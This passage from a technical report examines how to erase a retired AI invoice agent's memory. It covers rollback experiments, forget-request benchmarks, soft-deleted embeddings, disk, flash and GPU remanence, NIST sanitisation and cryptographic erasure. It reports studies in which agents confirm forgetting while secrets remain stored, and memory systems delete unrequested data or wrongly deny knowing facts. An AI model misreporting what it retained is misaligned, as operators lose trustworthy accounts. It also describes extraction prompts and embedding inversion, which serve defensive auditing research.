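steps. For example, if the invoice agent has completed 20 steps and read a confidential price at step 15, its state after step 14 is clean. The operator must rerun steps 15 to 20, which is 20 − 15 + 1 = 6 steps, compared with 20 for a complete restart. If the agent read the price at step 2, the operator would have to rerun 19.

Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can do better in the worst case, because the twin's later states don't exist anywhere and each run of *F* produces only one of them. The proof assumes that the operator can only read saved states or run the agent forward, and that the item affects every later state. For a rerun to give exactly the twin's state, the model must also choose its words without randomness, nothing irreversible may have happened outside, and the agent must read the same things at the later steps as it did before. That last condition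 often fails when people are involved, since a supplier who received a different question would have written a different answer.

The experiments ran the model Llama-3.1-8B in 280 sessions based on three public test suites. Some sessions introduced the item to be deleted through memory and others through a tool's output. Each session ended with a task that called for the deleted item or could reveal it. In a smaller set of 30 sessions per suite, the experimenters also tried six different prompts to draw the item out.

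| What the operator does | Item appears in the final task | Item appears under at least one of six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% |
| Deletes the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported |
| Tells the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Removes the source text but keeps what the agent made from it | 39–94% | 73–97% |
| Removes the source text and everything made from it | 0% | Not reported |
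| Reruns the session from the last clean state | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the memory record had no effect, because the session had already absorbed its content. Removing everything derived from the item stopped the leaks, but it also removed work that the twin would have done, such as a plan that depended only partly on the item.

Cutting the item out of the KV cache does not work either. The model computes the cached results for each word from the words before it, so the entries for later words may carry some of the item's content. When Yao and colleagues removed only the item's own entries, the item still leaked in 13 to 93 percent of sessions, depending on the suite. The agent's actions also ended up further from the twin's than if nobody had deleted anything.

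For a retired agent, the cache is a more temporary problem, because providers clear it on a schedule. Until they do, any claim that the agent's memory has been erased must explicitly exclude the cache.

### Asking the agent to forget

Some users tell an agent to forget something and take its word that it has. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such requests work. Its benchmark has 50 long invented dialogues in which users make 135 requests, such as forgetting a home address, everything medical, or everything from a certain period. Each dialogue also has a control version, with small talk in place of the requests, to distinguish systems that forgot a fact on request from systems that never stored it.

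To pass, a system must have stored the fact, stop revealing it, resist five standard tricks for extracting it, still remember unrelated facts and still be able to learn new ones. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a model given the full dialogue, with up to three underlying models. The best result was 1.5 percent, or two of the 135 requests, and most combinations passed none. The test is strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the request, but scores for forgetting alone were also low. The popular memory system Mem0, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, forgot correctly 8.5 percent of the time.

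In most systems, a deletion request did not change the memory it targeted. The simplest system has no way to delete anything, so it stored the request as another message. Another condenses each stretch of dialogue into notes and never edits them. After a request to replace an old fact with a new one, the agents usually gave the new value when asked, but the old value was often still stored, and the extraction tricks revealed it.

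Other systems removed or withheld too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, deleted a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could see the full dialogue and could not delete anything, often replied that it didn't have the information when asked about unrelated facts. If a manager at the manufacturer tells the invoice agent to wipe its supplier notes and the agent confirms, the manager should not put that confirmation in an attestation. The manager needs to delete the stores directly.

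### Deleted records inside a database

Even a direct deletion may only hide a record. Many agents search their memories by meaning, using embeddings, and the usual index for this is a graph that links each embedding to others close to it. Searches follow these links, so removing an embedding would break paths that other searches use. Database software therefore commonly uses soft deletion, which marks the embedding as deleted and omits it from results but leaves it in the file.

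Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, a widely used database of this kind, and deleted 500 of them. The database then returned nothing for the deleted records, but the index file was the same size as before and still contained all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. In a third product, Weaviate, the files grew slightly after the deletion, which suggests that the data stayed, but they could not read the file format to confirm it.

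A model trained for the purpose can often turn an embedding back into an approximation of the original text. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5 percent of the people's names and 46.4 percent of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 short biographies. They also recovered almost half of the patients' surnames from invented medical records with a regular format. To check whether some of the names were lucky guesses, they ran the model on random numbers, and it produced plausible names but never a correct one.

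Recovery from real hospital notes almost completely failed, because the model had not learned that kind of language. Further training on medical text raised the overlap with the original wording from near zero to about the level of the Wikipedia tests, though only for the notes the experimenters kept in the final comparison. The invoice agent's supplier notes might likewise be unreadable with one model and partly readable with a better one a year later. A surviving embedding should therefore count as a surviving copy in any erasure claim, even if nobody can read it yet. Rebuilding the index removes the embedding from the current file but not from earlier copies. Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key reduced recovery to zero in these tests, and Ameur and colleagues extend this idea to all the memories an agent derived from a deleted message.

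Memory software may also keep its own copies. Ameur and colleagues read the code of Mem0 and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. In a small trial with three secrets, they asked Mem0 to delete every memory on the relevant topics. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files.

### Deleting the whole agent

These experiments mostly concern an agent that has to forget one thing and keep working. Retiring an agent is simpler in one respect. If the manufacturer deletes every store that belongs to the invoice agent, it doesn't need a record of which summaries came from which messages, because it deletes them all. It does need a complete list of the stores.

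However, descendants in a store or session that is not on the list survive, and the original records that would help someone recognise them may now be gone. In this example, the most likely place to find them is the supplier's sub-agent. The invoice agent may have included a summary of past disputes when it asked the sub-agent to check a freight charge, and the sub-agent may have saved its own version. The supplier's memory would then contain material from the manufacturer's notes under a different name and in different words. Ding and colleagues point out that existing methods for tracing descendants assume a fully tracked graph without loops, but agents that pass work back and forth can create loops. This is another reason for the manufacturer to contact the supplier before deleting the agent's task history.

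An open session can also restore deleted content. Saleh and colleagues tested this by letting an agent save a secret that it had just recovered from a leftover summary. With Qwen, this raised the number of new sessions that could produce the secret from 64 of 76 to all 76. The other two models showed little or no consistent effect, probably because the leftover summary was already enough for them. The manufacturer should therefore end every session before deleting the memory store. Otherwise, an unfinished session may write a new summary into any store it can still reach.

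The simplification also doesn't apply if the company wants to keep part of the memory. Suppose it replaces the invoice agent with a newer one and transfers the supplier notes, except for those about one supplier whose contract requires deletion. It has to find every note that draws on that supplier's data, including general ones such as "three suppliers bill freight separately". This is the same selection problem as before. Without a lineage record, the safe choice is to discard all the derived notes and have the new agent write its own from the original records the company is allowed to keep.

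### Why a failed test does not prove erasure

An auditor might test an erasure claim by asking the agent, or a rebuilt version of it, for something it used to know. If the agent answers correctly and could not have learned the answer elsewhere, the information has survived. A wrong answer or a refusal is much weaker evidence of erasure, because information can survive without appearing in the reply.

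An agent may retain information but refuse to reveal it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini always rejected a prompt that imitated a debugging command, even when the secrets were in its memory and a direct question would often retrieve them. An auditor using only that prompt would have found no leaks. In one of the test suites that Yao and colleagues used, agents told to forget an item never revealed it in the final task, which did not ask for it. But every agent revealed it in response to at least one of the six prompts, and asking what it had been told to forget was often enough.

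Automatic scoring can also miss an answer. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program expected a different answer format from the one the question asked for. As a result, two models officially scored zero, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

Information can also influence an agent that never states it. Yao and colleagues gave agents a preference against a certain provider, withdrew the preference, and then let them choose between that provider and a similar one. A twin agent that had never seen the preference chose the other provider 32 percent of the time. Agents that kept their own summaries after the experimenters removed the source text chose it 80 percent of the time. None of them mentioned the withdrawn preference, so a search of their replies would have found no leak.

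A failed test still counts for something, and the amount depends on how often the test succeeds when the information is there. Let *s* be the auditor's initial probability that the information survives, and *r* the chance that the test would reveal it if it did. After a failed test, the probability of survival is

*s*(1 − *r*) / (*s*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *s*)

Suppose the auditor starts with a 50 percent probability that the information survives, and the test recovers surviving information 68 percent of the time (*r* = 0.68), as the single question in the main test of *AfterDeleteBench* did. If the test fails, the probability falls to about 24 percent. Asking again would help only if the second question had an independent chance of success, and it usually doesn't. Of the 3,088 recoveries that Saleh and colleagues observed across all their questioning strategies, 3,081 came on the first question.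 For a real agent, the auditor also doesn't know *r*, since measuring it would require a comparable agent that certainly still had the information.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 sources, applies the same caution to systems that mark a memory as withdrawn and tell the agent not to read it. Testing can show that the agent ignores the memory, but this doesn't establish that the memory and what the agent learned from it are gone.

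After a complete retirement, there may be no agent left to question, so evidence that its data was erased has to come from the places where the data was stored. If the manufacturer has deleted the instructions and credentials but forgotten the memory database, every request to the agent will fail, but anyone who can open the database file can still read the supplier notes.

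## What survives on disks, in memory chips and in backups?

If the manufacturer finds the invoice agent's memory database and deletes the file, programs can no longer open it, but the supplier notes may still be physically present on the drive. Data that stays recoverable after a deletion or a power cut is called *remanence*. How much remains, and for how long, depends on the medium. The invoice agent has left data on several media, including the company's own disks, the model provider's servers and graphics processors, and whatever the storage firm uses for its backups.

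### Magnetic disks

A magnetic disk records data as magnetised regions on a spinning platter. The operating system keeps an index of which regions belong to which file. When a user deletes a file, the system usually removes only the index entry and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until the system writes something else there, which may take minutes or years depending on how heavily the disk is used.

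The obvious remedy is to overwrite the contents, but specialists long disagreed about how many times. In *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, Gutmann (1996) argued that a sensitive enough microscope might still detect overwritten data, because a write head doesn't return to exactly the same position each time and new data doesn't completely cancel the magnetisation underneath. Gutmann proposed 35 passes to cover every way of encoding data that disks then used, though no single disk needed all of them. Erasure products adopted the full 35 anyway, and Gutmann complained in a later epilogue that some people treated them as "a kind of voodoo incantation".

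In the online NBER essay *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?*, economist Daniel Feenberg describes looking for evidence that anyone had ever read overwritten data in this way. He found no laboratory that claimed it could. Of the 18 references in Gutmann's paper, those he could locate did not mention the possibility, and later articles that did mention it cited only Gutmann. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to disclose such a method, so Feenberg's findings cover only what is publicly known.

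Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar measured the chances in 2008 on disks they had overwritten. On a used disk of a then-modern type, they identified a single earlier bit correctly about 56 percent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50 percent. A character takes eight bits, so the chance of reading one character correctly is

0.56⁸ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. For a ten-character word, the chance is less than one in 10²⁰.

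The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines many companies follow, came to a similar view. In the 2006 edition of those guidelines, quoted in *More on the recoverability of overwritten data*, NIST considered one overwrite enough to prevent even a laboratory from recovering data from ATA disks made after 2001 that hold more than 15 gigabytes. In the public draft of the newest edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) advise against multiple overwrites because they add very little protection. A company that wants more assurance should use a stronger method instead.

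For magnetic disks, then, the practical problem is whether overwriting reaches everything. A disk can retire faulty regions that still contain data, and ordinary write commands no longer reach them. Software can also miss working regions. Many privacy tools try to erase deleted files by creating one big file that fills the free space. Garfinkel and Malan (2006), in *One Big File Is Not Enough*, tested this method on several file systems, which are the schemes operating systems use to organise a disk. The method overwrote the deleted contents on three file systems common on Windows and Mac computers, but not on three used with Linux. In one case, as much as 60 of a device's 488 megabytes were not overwritten. The names of deleted files also tended to survive, which matters if an agent names its notes after the suppliers they describe.

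### Flash drives

A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data as electric charge in flash memory chips. It can write to a single *page* of a few kilobytes, but it can erase only a whole *block*, which typically contains 64 to 256 pages, so changing a page in place would mean copying and erasing the entire block around it.

The drive's controller avoids this by writing the new version to an empty page and updating its map of where each piece of data is stored. The computer can no longer read the old page, but its contents remain until the controller erases the block. If the manufacturer overwrites the supplier notes with zeros, the controller may therefore put the zeros in new pages and leave the notes in the old ones.

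In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) tested erasure methods by filling drives with a recognisable pattern, applying a method, taking the drives apart and reading the chips directly. In a preliminary test with 1,000 small files, they found up to 16 old copies of the same file. The drives also had 6 to 25 percent more physical storage than advertised, and the controller could keep old data in the surplus.

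Most drives have a built-in erase command, which should be the most reliable method because the manufacturer knows where the drive stores data. Wei and colleagues collected 12 drives. Eight offered the standard command, and the researchers could check the result on seven of those. It worked reliably on four. On two others it usually erased only the first addressable block, but those drives reported the failure. The seventh reported success but had erased nothing, and its file system still opened normally.

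| Method | What Wei and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Reliable on 4 of 7 drives |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but about 1 gigabyte remained on one drive after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | Every published procedure failed in at least some tests |
| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79–87% of the deleted data remained on the SSD tested |
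| Applying a strong magnetic field | All data remained on all seven chips |

The single-file results are the most relevant to an agent's memory, because an operator often wants to erase one database and keep using the drive. Wei and colleagues' summary gives a range of 4 to 75 percent for the share of the files' contents that survived on the SSDs, although the lowest figures from individual runs were close to zero. USB sticks did no better. Results varied widely even with the same procedure, so an operator could not have predicted how much would remain.

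These drives are at least 15 years old, and a dozen of them aren't enough to estimate the failure rate of drives on sale now. Operating systems now routinely use the TRIM command to tell an SSD which data is no longer needed, and this often leads the controller to erase deleted files sooner. But the controller decides when to erase them, and Wei and colleagues warned that TRIM had no reliable effect on security. The underlying cause has not changed. Chandramouli and Hibbard explained in 2025 that a flash drive has spare cells and moves data around to spread the wear, so a user can't reach every place where sensitive data has been.

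Wei and colleagues read the chips with equipment they built for about $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200. If the invoice agent's database was on an unencrypted SSD, the manufacturer should assume that a moderately skilled person who obtained the drive could find parts of it. A database that the agent updated every day may have left many old versions on the drive, including notes that the agent had corrected long before it was retired.

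### Working memory

A running agent also has data in working memory, or DRAM, which holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. The data can persist briefly after the power goes off, although people often assume it vanishes immediately.

Halderman and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, showed that memory chips lose their contents gradually after power is cut. They tested memory from six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, complete loss took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds, and the newer chips tended to lose their contents faster. Cooling the chips slows the loss considerably. At about −50°C, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. In liquid nitrogen, 0.17 percent had changed after an hour.

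Recovery is harder on later computers, partly because their memory controllers scramble data before storing it. The scrambling is mainly meant to reduce electrical interference, and Yitbarek and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot*, found that on Intel machines with DDR4 memory it was too weak to work as encryption. Some newer server processors do encrypt working memory. In a passage quoted by TechRepublic, Gutmann also expected the "ever-shrinking" dimensions of memory devices to make data increasingly difficult to recover.

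This risk is brief and easy to rule out when an agent is retired, because someone would have to reach the machine within seconds or minutes of the shutdown. Whoever signs an attestation the next day can reasonably treat ordinary DRAM as empty if the machine stayed off. The more likely problem is that the machine was never shut down, since a provider's servers run continuously. Ending the agent's process only returns its memory to the operating system, which normally clears each part before giving it to another program. Systems also copy working memory to a drive when they run short of space or hibernate, and everything that applies to data on disks and SSDs then applies to that copy.

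### Graphics processors

Most large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A GPU divides work into small programs called kernels. While a kernel runs, it can use a small, fast scratch area called local memory. Some GPUs did not clear this area between kernels, so a program could read what another user's program had left there.

The security company Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw in January 2024 and named it LeftoverLocals. It affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers ran a language model as one user and a listening program as another on the same machine, and the listening program collected enough data to reconstruct the model's replies. On one AMD card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a kernel ran, which added up to about 181 megabytes over a whole reply from a seven-billion-parameter model.

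Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 chips, but some older devices, including a MacBook Air with the M2 chip, were still vulnerable at the time of the disclosure. Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination released a corrected driver. AMD planned a new operating mode that would clear the memory between programs, but expected to leave it off unless an administrator turned it on. Nvidia, whose GPUs dominate in AI data centres, told the researchers that its devices were not affected.

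LeftoverLocals leaked data while the model was running, and the next programs to run would soon overwrite the scratch area, so it doesn't show that a retired agent's data would stay in a GPU for long. But it shows that the separation between customers on shared hardware can depend on a setting or driver version that none of them can see. The main memory of an AI accelerator is usually a stack of DRAM chips, so its contents should also fade without power. Halderman and colleagues measured fading times in older desktop and laptop memory, though, and those times may not apply to accelerators.

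### What turns up on second-hand drives

Studies of used equipment show how often owners fail to erase data properly or don't try, whereas the experimenters in laboratory tests do try.

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat published one of the first large studies of used hard disks in 2003. They bought 158 disks and found that previous owners had properly erased only 12 of the 129 that still worked. The disks contained more than 5,000 credit card numbers. Many owners had deleted their files or reformatted the disk, which replaced the index but left most of the contents.

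In 2018 researchers at the University of Hertfordshire examined 100 second-hand flash memory cards. Owners had left 36 unerased, and the researchers recovered data from another 31 whose owners had formatted them or deleted the files. Only 25 showed signs of proper erasure. The next year, the erasure company Blancco and the recovery company Ontrack bought 159 drives on eBay and found sensitive data on 42 percent of them, although the sellers had assured Blancco that the drives were properly erased. This is the closest these studies come to testing an attestation, and the sellers' assurances were clearly poor evidence of erasure.

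Companies have similar problems when they reuse equipment internally. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* cites a Blancco survey, published in 2026, which found that over 30 percent of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year. A third of those leaks came from drives or devices reused with data still on them, so about one enterprise in ten had such a leak. Blancco sells erasure software, however, and has an interest in the result.

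None of these samples was random, and people who sell drives online may be more careless than a large cloud provider. The studies also counted ordinary documents rather than agent memories. They support a narrower conclusion that also applies to agents: when a drive leaves an organisation with readable data on it, the usual reason is that nobody erased it properly, and recovering the data seldom takes special equipment.

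### Replicas, snapshots and backups

In a cloud service, the traces of data left on any one drive may matter less than the number of complete copies. Providers keep *replicas*, which are live copies on other machines, so that a drive failure doesn't destroy data. A *snapshot* preserves a disk or database as it was at one moment. The operator or the provider also keeps backups, usually for a set time.

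A deletion normally spreads to the replicas, because their purpose is to match the original. Snapshots and backups are meant to survive it. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a customer who deletes a virtual disk still has every snapshot of it. When versioning is on in Amazon's S3 storage service, an ordinary deletion adds a marker that hides the file, and the earlier versions stay until the customer or an automatic rule removes them.

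Cloud providers then delete data on their own schedules. Google says that removing cloud data from its active systems takes about two months from the customer's request, which often includes a recovery period of up to 30 days in case the customer deleted something by mistake. Copies in Google's backups should expire within six months of the request. When a Microsoft cloud subscription ends, the customer normally has 90 days to retrieve its data, and Microsoft deletes the data within another 90 days. A legal obligation to preserve records can extend these periods.

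The delays can add up. Suppose the storage firm keeps each of the invoice agent's nightly backups for *r* days. The firm rents its storage from a cloud provider, which may take another *p* days to remove whatever the firm deletes. If the manufacturer deletes the live database on day *t*, the last scheduled copy should be gone by day

*t* + *r* + *p*

With *r* = 90 and *p* = 180, this is 270 days after the deletion. The manufacturer could ask the firm to delete the backups immediately, which would remove the first 90 days but not the provider's 180. An accurate attestation signed in the first week would have to give a future expiry date for the backups, and someone would have to check on that date that they had expired.

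A backup can also bring the agent back. If the manufacturer's database server fails two months after the retirement and an administrator restores it from an old backup, the supplier notes return with everything else. The administrator may never have heard of the invoice agent, so the company needs to keep a list of what it has deleted and delete those items again after any restoration. Copies that staff made outside the backup schedule, such as a snapshot before a software update, have no expiry date unless someone sets one.

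### Clear, purge and destroy

No erasure method protects against every conceivable effort to recover the data, so NIST defines sanitisation as making access infeasible "for a given level of effort". In September 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final second revision of NIST's sanitisation guidelines, replacing the 2014 version. NIST describes the main change as a shift from hands-on instructions to managing an organisation's whole sanitisation programme. For most techniques, the guidelines now refer readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard that specifies techniques for each kind of device. They keep the same three levels of sanitisation.

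| Level | What it should withstand | Typical method | What a cloud customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the device's normal interface | Overwriting every location a user can reach, or a factory reset | Overwrite a virtual disk, with uncertain effect on the physical one |
| Purge | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while the device may remain usable | Built-in sanitise commands, or destroying an encryption key | At most, destroy a key |
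| Destroy | The same techniques, with the device left unusable | Melting, burning or disintegrating it | Nothing |

These levels are a standard way to state how much recovery effort an erasure should withstand. An SSD may meet the definition of clear while old copies of the supplier notes remain on its chips, since nobody can request those copies through the normal interface. Clearing is enough if the manufacturer is passing the drive to another department and the notes are not very sensitive, but it doesn't support a claim that no one could recover them. The final text, as Connolly quotes it, recommends purge over clear whenever possible.

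Even physical destruction can leave data behind, because shredded pieces still hold some, and they hold more as drives store data more densely. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding and pulverising for anything above the lowest security category. They also no longer consider strong magnetic fields a dependable way to erase disks, because existing equipment is too weak for some newer ones. Wei and colleagues' test on seven chips showed that this method was never suitable for flash memory.

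### Verifying, validating and certifying

The guidelines distinguish *verification* from *validation*, which people often confuse. Verification establishes whether the technique finished properly, for example by checking the tool's completion status and any errors. Validation is a decision about whether the data has been removed to the required level. If a technician applies a magnetic field to an SSD and the machine completes its cycle without an error, verification succeeds, but the result should fail validation because the method doesn't work on flash.

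Validation is harder when the method is suitable but the device is faulty. The drive that reported success after erasing nothing would have passed a check of its completion status. A validator who saw the right command, the right type of drive and no errors would probably have approved it too. Just connecting the drive would have revealed the failure. Yet under the guidelines, reading back a sample of the contents is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it, and BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, reports that this is unchanged in the final version.

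The sample would catch the crudest failures. Without it, the assurance depends largely on the drive's manufacturer having implemented the command correctly, and Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that an organisation using these commands has to trust the vendor. The arguments for leaving the sample out are that it takes time on large drives and that a clean sample could create false confidence, because reading an SSD through its normal interface can't detect old copies in its spare area.

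After sanitising a device, the organisation should complete a certificate. The sample form in the draft of July 2025 asks for details such as these:

- the manufacturer, model, serial number and type of medium
- the level, the technique, and the tool with its version
- how someone verified the result
- where the device is going next, if known
- the name, position, date, location, contact details and signature of the person responsible

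The form provides much more information than the deletion reply from Anthropic's memory stores. An auditor could use it to find the device, check whether the technique suited it and question the person who signed. The form also has an optional entry for whether backups exist and where they are. That entry is probably the most important one for the invoice agent, whose notes went to the storage firm every night.

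The certificate covers one device. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation has lost track of some of its media, its records will show only that it sanitised particular items, not whether it sanitised all of them. Suppose the manufacturer moved the invoice agent's database to a new server two years ago and put the old drive in a cupboard. The certificate for the new drive would be accurate, but the old drive would still contain two-year-old supplier notes.

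Specialists have not agreed on how much evidence is enough. The two people who wrote the NIST revision took part in a January 2026 webinar held by SNIA, a storage industry association. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), the slides from that webinar, lists what counts as "proof" of sanitisation as an open question for the standards.

### Why a cloud customer can seldom do this

Filling in any entry on the certificate requires knowing which device held the data, and a cloud customer usually doesn't know. The provider may split a database across many drives and move the parts between machines without telling anyone. The customer sees a virtual disk or a storage folder, with no serial number to record.

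A customer's control over erasing data depends on the kind of service. Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage* explains that customers who rent virtual machines can run their own sanitisation procedures on storage volumes but can't access the hardware. On a platform that runs the customer's application, customers can delete data only through the application, and the provider is responsible for the physical media. The operator of an agent on a hosted platform is in a similar position.

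Overwriting a virtual disk may not erase the original data. When a customer writes zeros, the provider's storage software may put them in a new location and leave the old data in place, and an SSD's controller may then do the same. The customer reads back zeros whether or not the old data remains. Snapshots taken before the overwrite still contain the original data.

The provider could sanitise the drives but has good reason to wait, because they also hold other customers' data. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that when one customer leaves and another starts using the same drive, the provider may erase only part of it. They prefer erasing the whole device, since it's hard to be sure that the departing customer's data never spread to other areas, but they accept that partial erasure is better than none. Large providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, say they follow NIST's guidelines when they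 take a drive out of service. That may happen years after the invoice agent is retired, and the provider would not normally notify the manufacturer.

Chandramouli and Hibbard conclude that destroying the encryption key may be the only workable way to purge data from virtual storage. The customer doesn't need to find the drives, but the method works only if the data was encrypted from the start and no copy of the key survives. IEEE was still developing more specific recommendations for cloud and virtual storage in January 2026, according to SNIA's slides.

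The manufacturer can still get useful evidence from each party. If it kept the memory database on its own server, it can remove the drive, purge or destroy it, and complete a certificate with the drive's serial number. It can ask the storage firm for a list of the backups that contained the database and the date when each one expires. The model provider will probably offer only its published retention periods and an auditor's report on how it disposes of drives. That report describes the provider's usual practice, so it can't confirm that the invoice agent's adapter has gone from any particular device.

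## Does destroying the encryption key destroy the agent?

The manufacturer can't reach the drives that hold the invoice agent's backups, and it may not know about every copy. With cryptographic erasure, the operator encrypts the data before storing it and later destroys the key. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable at once, including copies nobody can find, because they all need the same key. Someone trying to guess a 256-bit key faces about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

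Such a key is 32 bytes long, so it is much easier to guard and erase than a database, but also much easier to copy.

### Forgetting a backup tape

Dark Reading's *Cryptographic Erasure Moving Beyond Hard Drive Destruction* traces the first public proposal of cryptographic erasure to *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996). At the time, organisations backed up their files on tape and often kept the tapes forever, in a cellar or at another site. To erase one file completely, an operator had to mount every tape that contained it and could easily miss one.

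In Boneh and Lipton's system, the backup software encrypts each file with a random key as it writes the file to tape. When the user wants the file gone, the system erases the key and leaves the tapes unchanged. After that, even the file's owner can't read it. With ordinary encryption, the owner keeps the key, and a court could order the owner to reveal it. Keys can also expire on a schedule. If the system makes a new key for a document every month and keeps only the last twelve, copies more than a year old become unreadable automatically.

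The hard part was backing up the keys. If a disk crash destroyed the only copies, every tape would be useless, but if the tapes held readable copies, no key could ever be permanently deleted. Boneh and Lipton put all the keys in one file and encrypted it with a new master key at every backup. An operator records the master key on paper or a floppy disk, never on the tape, and destroys the previous master key. A deleted key remains recoverable from the latest backup until the next backup replaces the master key, which takes up to 24 hours if backups are daily.

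In *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), a message on the cypherpunks mailing list, a participant objected that keys are data too, so encrypting data and destroying the key only moves the problem. The participant also suspected that many internet providers would keep backups of the disk with the keys on it. Both points are fair, but moving the problem helps because the operator only has to know where the key has been, not where all the encrypted backups are.

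### The conditions

The draft NIST guidelines by Chandramouli and Hibbard allow an organisation to rely on this method only if all the data was encrypted before it reached the storage medium. They rule it out if someone turned encryption on after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened, unless the organisation sanitised the medium before turning encryption on. On a flash drive, for example, the old readable version may still be on the chips.

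The cipher and the key also have to be strong. The effort needed to read the data without the key is

min(strength of the key, strength of the cipher)

so a long key doesn't compensate for a weak cipher. Because tapes last so long, Boneh and Lipton recommended longer keys than people normally used. The same concern applies to an attestation, since anyone who keeps the encrypted data can try again with better methods in twenty years.

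The operator must destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies held in escrow (deposited with a third party). A second key, called a wrapping key, often encrypts the first, and the operator must be able to destroy that key too. Encryption software tends to keep its keys in ordinary files, and Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining cryptographic erasure with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed every copy. According to NIST's announcement (2025), the final guidelines clarify when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable and refer to an international standard for erasing keys.

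Finally, there must be no readable copy outside the encrypted storage. This is probably the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet. To use its notes, the agent's software has to decrypt them and send them to the model. If the company rents the model, readable notes reach the provider with every request and may stay in its logs. Staff may also have exported some to a spreadsheet.

### When the conditions fail

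Some drives are designed to meet most of these conditions automatically. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything written to it with a key that it generates and stores internally, so replacing that key should erase the drive in a fraction of a second. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) analysed the built-in software of nine such models from three manufacturers, which together made about 60 percent of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018.

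They rated the data on five models as compromised and on a sixth as probably compromised. The result for two others depended on the settings, and only one model was probably safe. On many of the models, someone with the drive could recover all the data without the password or any other secret. This was usually because the drive checked the password but didn't need it to compute the encryption key, so everything required for decryption was already on the drive. BitLocker, the encryption software in Windows, made the problem worse by turning off its own encryption whenever a drive supported hardware encryption.

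The study dealt with stolen drives whose keys still existed, so it doesn't show that replacing the key would have failed. But one weakness is relevant to erasure, because a drive that moves data around to spread wear may also move its key and leave an older, unprotected copy behind. At least one model had this problem, and its manufacturer told the researchers that its later drives kept the key information in a fixed place.

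Meijer and van Gastel also point out that the industry's compliance tests would not have found these faults. The tests check whether a drive responds correctly to commands, and a badly designed drive can do that.

The manufacturers confirmed the findings and released or prepared updates for the models they still supported. Not every drive was vulnerable. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published Seagate's statement that its self-encrypting drives had certified protection against these attacks. The sample is too old and too small for estimating what share of current drives are vulnerable.

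Similar failures can happen in an agent's memory. Chakraborttii and colleagues, who recovered names from deleted embeddings, proposed encrypting each user's embeddings with a key that is used for a limited period, and destroying the key when the user asks for deletion. They describe several ways this could go wrong. If the software keeps its keys in SQLite, a common database, deleting a key only marks its space as free, so the key may still be in the file. Someone who controls the computer could read a key from working memory while the key is in use. And any embedding someone copied in readable form before the deletion stays readable.

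Their system also produces a signed record of each key change, which they present as cryptographic proof of deletion. The record covers the user's identifier, the old and new epochs, and the time. It is good evidence that the operator reported a key change at that time, but it can't show whether another copy of the old key exists.

### Giving a summary a key that depends on its sources

Even if all these conditions hold, giving each item its own key isn't enough for an agent that writes its own memories. Destroying the key to a supplier's email leaves the invoice agent's summary of that email readable.

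Ameur and colleagues designed a scheme called Linera to prevent this. Each memory's key depends on the keys of everything in the prompt when the model wrote that memory, including new messages, recent conversation and any older memories the software retrieved. These items are the memory's *parents*. The software can record what was in the prompt, so it doesn't have to work out which items the model used.

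The keys for original messages come from a puncturable pseudorandom function. An ordinary pseudorandom function takes a secret and a label and returns a value that looks random to anyone without the secret. Linera gives every item a label and uses the returned value as its key. With a puncturable function, the operator can replace the secret with a new one that still gives the right value for every label except one, and the new secret can't be used to recover that label's value.

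This relies on a tree of random-looking numbers called seeds. Hashing a seed in two different ways produces the two seeds below it, and so on down to one seed for each label. Hashing can't be reversed, so a lower seed doesn't reveal the one above it. In a tree with the four labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, the software at first needs to keep only the top seed. To puncture 01, it computes the seed for 00 and the seed above 10 and 11, keeps only those two, and destroys the top seed. It can still compute the keys for 00, 10 and 11, but it can no longer compute the one for 01. Linera's labels are 32 bits long, so each puncture adds at most 32 seeds to the secret.

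Let *S* be the secret, *F* the puncturable function and *t*ₒ the label of item *o*. If *o* is an original message, its key is

*k*ₒ = *F*(*S*, *t*ₒ)

If the agent wrote *o* while it could see *m* other items, the key is

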